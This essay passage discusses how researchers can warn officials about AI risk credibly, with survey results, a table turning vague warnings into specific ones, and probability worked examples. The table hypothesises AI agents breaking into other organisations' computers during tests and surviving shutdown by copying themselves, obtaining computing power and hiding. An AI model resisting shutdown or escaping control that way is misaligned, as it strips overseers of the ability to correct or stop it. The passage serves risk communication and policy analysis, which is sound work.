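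Arguments without new evidence mostly persuade people who are new to a subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 people before and after a talk at Harvard by Soares, who thinks that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. The median estimate of the risk rose from around 50% to around 70%. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Ten is too few to show that experts became less worried, but a ministry will usually ask its own experts about a warning, and the talk did not persuade such people to raise their estimates.

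Open alarm can still win politicians' attention. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) describes how the group ControlAI warns British parliamentarians directly about the dangers. The group later passed 140 briefings. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, 11 MPs from three parties, including some of the group's supporters, then backed an amendment that would give the government binding powers over catastrophic AI risk. The Commons had not yet considered the amendment when that assessment appeared. An MP risks little by backing an amendment, and nobody knows how many would have done so without the briefings. It is also too early to know whether these MPs will trust the group less if several years pass without the harms it warned about.

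### Rewriting a warning line by line

A warner can save a doubtful official much work by stating the event, its size, date, mechanism and probability, and the action requested, and by offering evidence that others can check. The warner should also disclose their interests, because the official will discount for them anyway, and probably by more if they come out later. The warner should list their past forecasting errors too, because people's impressions of a forecaster's record can be very wrong.

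A warning that gives a probability should state the assumptions behind it, because a forecast can already include a guess about how governments will respond. Kestin and Soares, for example, asked their audience to assume that AI companies would carry on largely unimpeded.

The table shows a hypothetical letter from a researcher at an AI company to a minister, first as a vague warning and then as one the minister could use.

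| Vague line | Usable line |
|---|---|
| AI agents are slipping out of our control. | Agents have broken into other organisations' computers during tests, but we can still shut them down. To survive a shutdown, an agent would also have to copy itself, obtain computing power and hide. |
| Experts fear a catastrophe. | If companies carry on as they are, I think there is a 10% chance that an agent will keep running for a month while its developer tries to stop it. Two colleagues whom I asked separately said 3% and 20%. |
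| It could happen at any time. | Today's agents aren't capable enough. My estimate is for 2028. |
| The evidence is overwhelming. | I enclose the records of all 40 of our tests, including the 33 in which the agent failed. The AI Security Institute can repeat them. |
| Nobody can afford to be complacent. | If a model does all three things in a sealed test during 2027, I will raise my estimate to about 60%. If none does, I will cut it to about 4%. |
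| We only want to keep people safe. | I own shares in my employer, and strict rules might hurt our smaller rivals more than us. |
| We have been saying this for years. | In 2025 I expected this to happen by the middle of 2026. I was wrong because I overrated how well agents could hide. |
| Governments must act before it is too late. | Spend £1 million on outside tests in 2027. If a model passes, make companies rehearse shutting down their agents before 2028. |

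The minister may think the researcher's 10% is far too high and put the chance at 2%. Suppose the rehearsals would cost £10 million and prevent £200 million of damage if an agent escaped, so the threshold is 5%. Suppose also that both think a model has a 65% chance of passing the test if an escape is coming and a 5% chance if it isn't. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 13.

| | Researcher | Minister |
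|---|---|---|
| Estimate now | 10% | 2% |
| Estimate if a model passes | 59% | 21% |
| Estimate if none passes | 4% | 0.7% |

Today the researcher would order the rehearsals and the minister wouldn't. After the tests they would agree, whatever the result, because their estimates would both be above 5% or both below it. To the minister, the tests are worth about £2 million on average, twice what they cost. They are worth almost as much to the researcher, because they would probably save the £10 million. If the letter had asked for an immediate halt to AI development, the minister would probably have refused, and the two would have learned nothing by 2028.

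### Speaking early or keeping quiet

Even a usable warning is likely to turn out wrong if the event it describes is improbable, so the warner has to decide whether to speak at all. In 2023 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher at Cambridge, cautioned people worried about extinction that if they sounded the loudest alarm over models that turned out to be harmless, officials might not listen when a dangerous one arrived.

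One reply was that campaigners against nuclear war have held public attention since the 1960s even though no such war has happened. But that example is easy to remember because the movement lasted, and nobody has counted the movements that faded. Nuclear campaigners could also point to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, as Trippenbach and colleagues note, while people who warn about AI have no comparable disaster to cite.

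Katja Grace argued that a severe enough danger justifies up to 99 false alarms, and she thinks the fear of crying wolf is the problem. If everyone assumes they get only one chance to raise an alarm, people who see a real but unlikely danger will keep quiet until it is undeniable, and institutions will lose the early warnings they most need.

Which of them is right depends partly on how much a false alarm reduces a researcher's credibility. Suppose a researcher sees a 5% chance of a disaster this year and a 30% chance of an equally bad one in three years. Officials have a 50% chance of acting on a first warning, and acting would prevent the disaster. If the researcher warns only about the later danger, the chance of preventing a disaster is 30% × 50%, or 15%. Warning about both does better only if officials are still at least about 41% likely to act on the second warning after a false alarm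 this year. Nobody has measured how much false alarms about AI reduce officials' willingness to act on later warnings. The weather studies suggest that the reduction could be modest, but an expensive, embarrassing response to the first alarm would make it larger.

Researchers can influence how much trust they lose if the danger they warned about doesn't appear. Officials who spent £1 million on tests because of a 5% chance have much less reason to feel cheated than officials who closed an industry because a scientist was certain. For the same reason, people who exaggerate to get attention make officials less likely to believe the next warning, even if it comes from a colleague who didn't exaggerate.

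Institutions can also leave less of the decision about when to warn to individuals. Weather services publish a forecast every day, so a forecaster doesn't have to risk a reputation by choosing when to speak up. A government could ask its AI experts for the same few probabilities every three months and publish them next to the outcomes. A rise from 2% to 4% would then appear in a routine report, early enough for a cheap response and without anyone having to raise an alarm.
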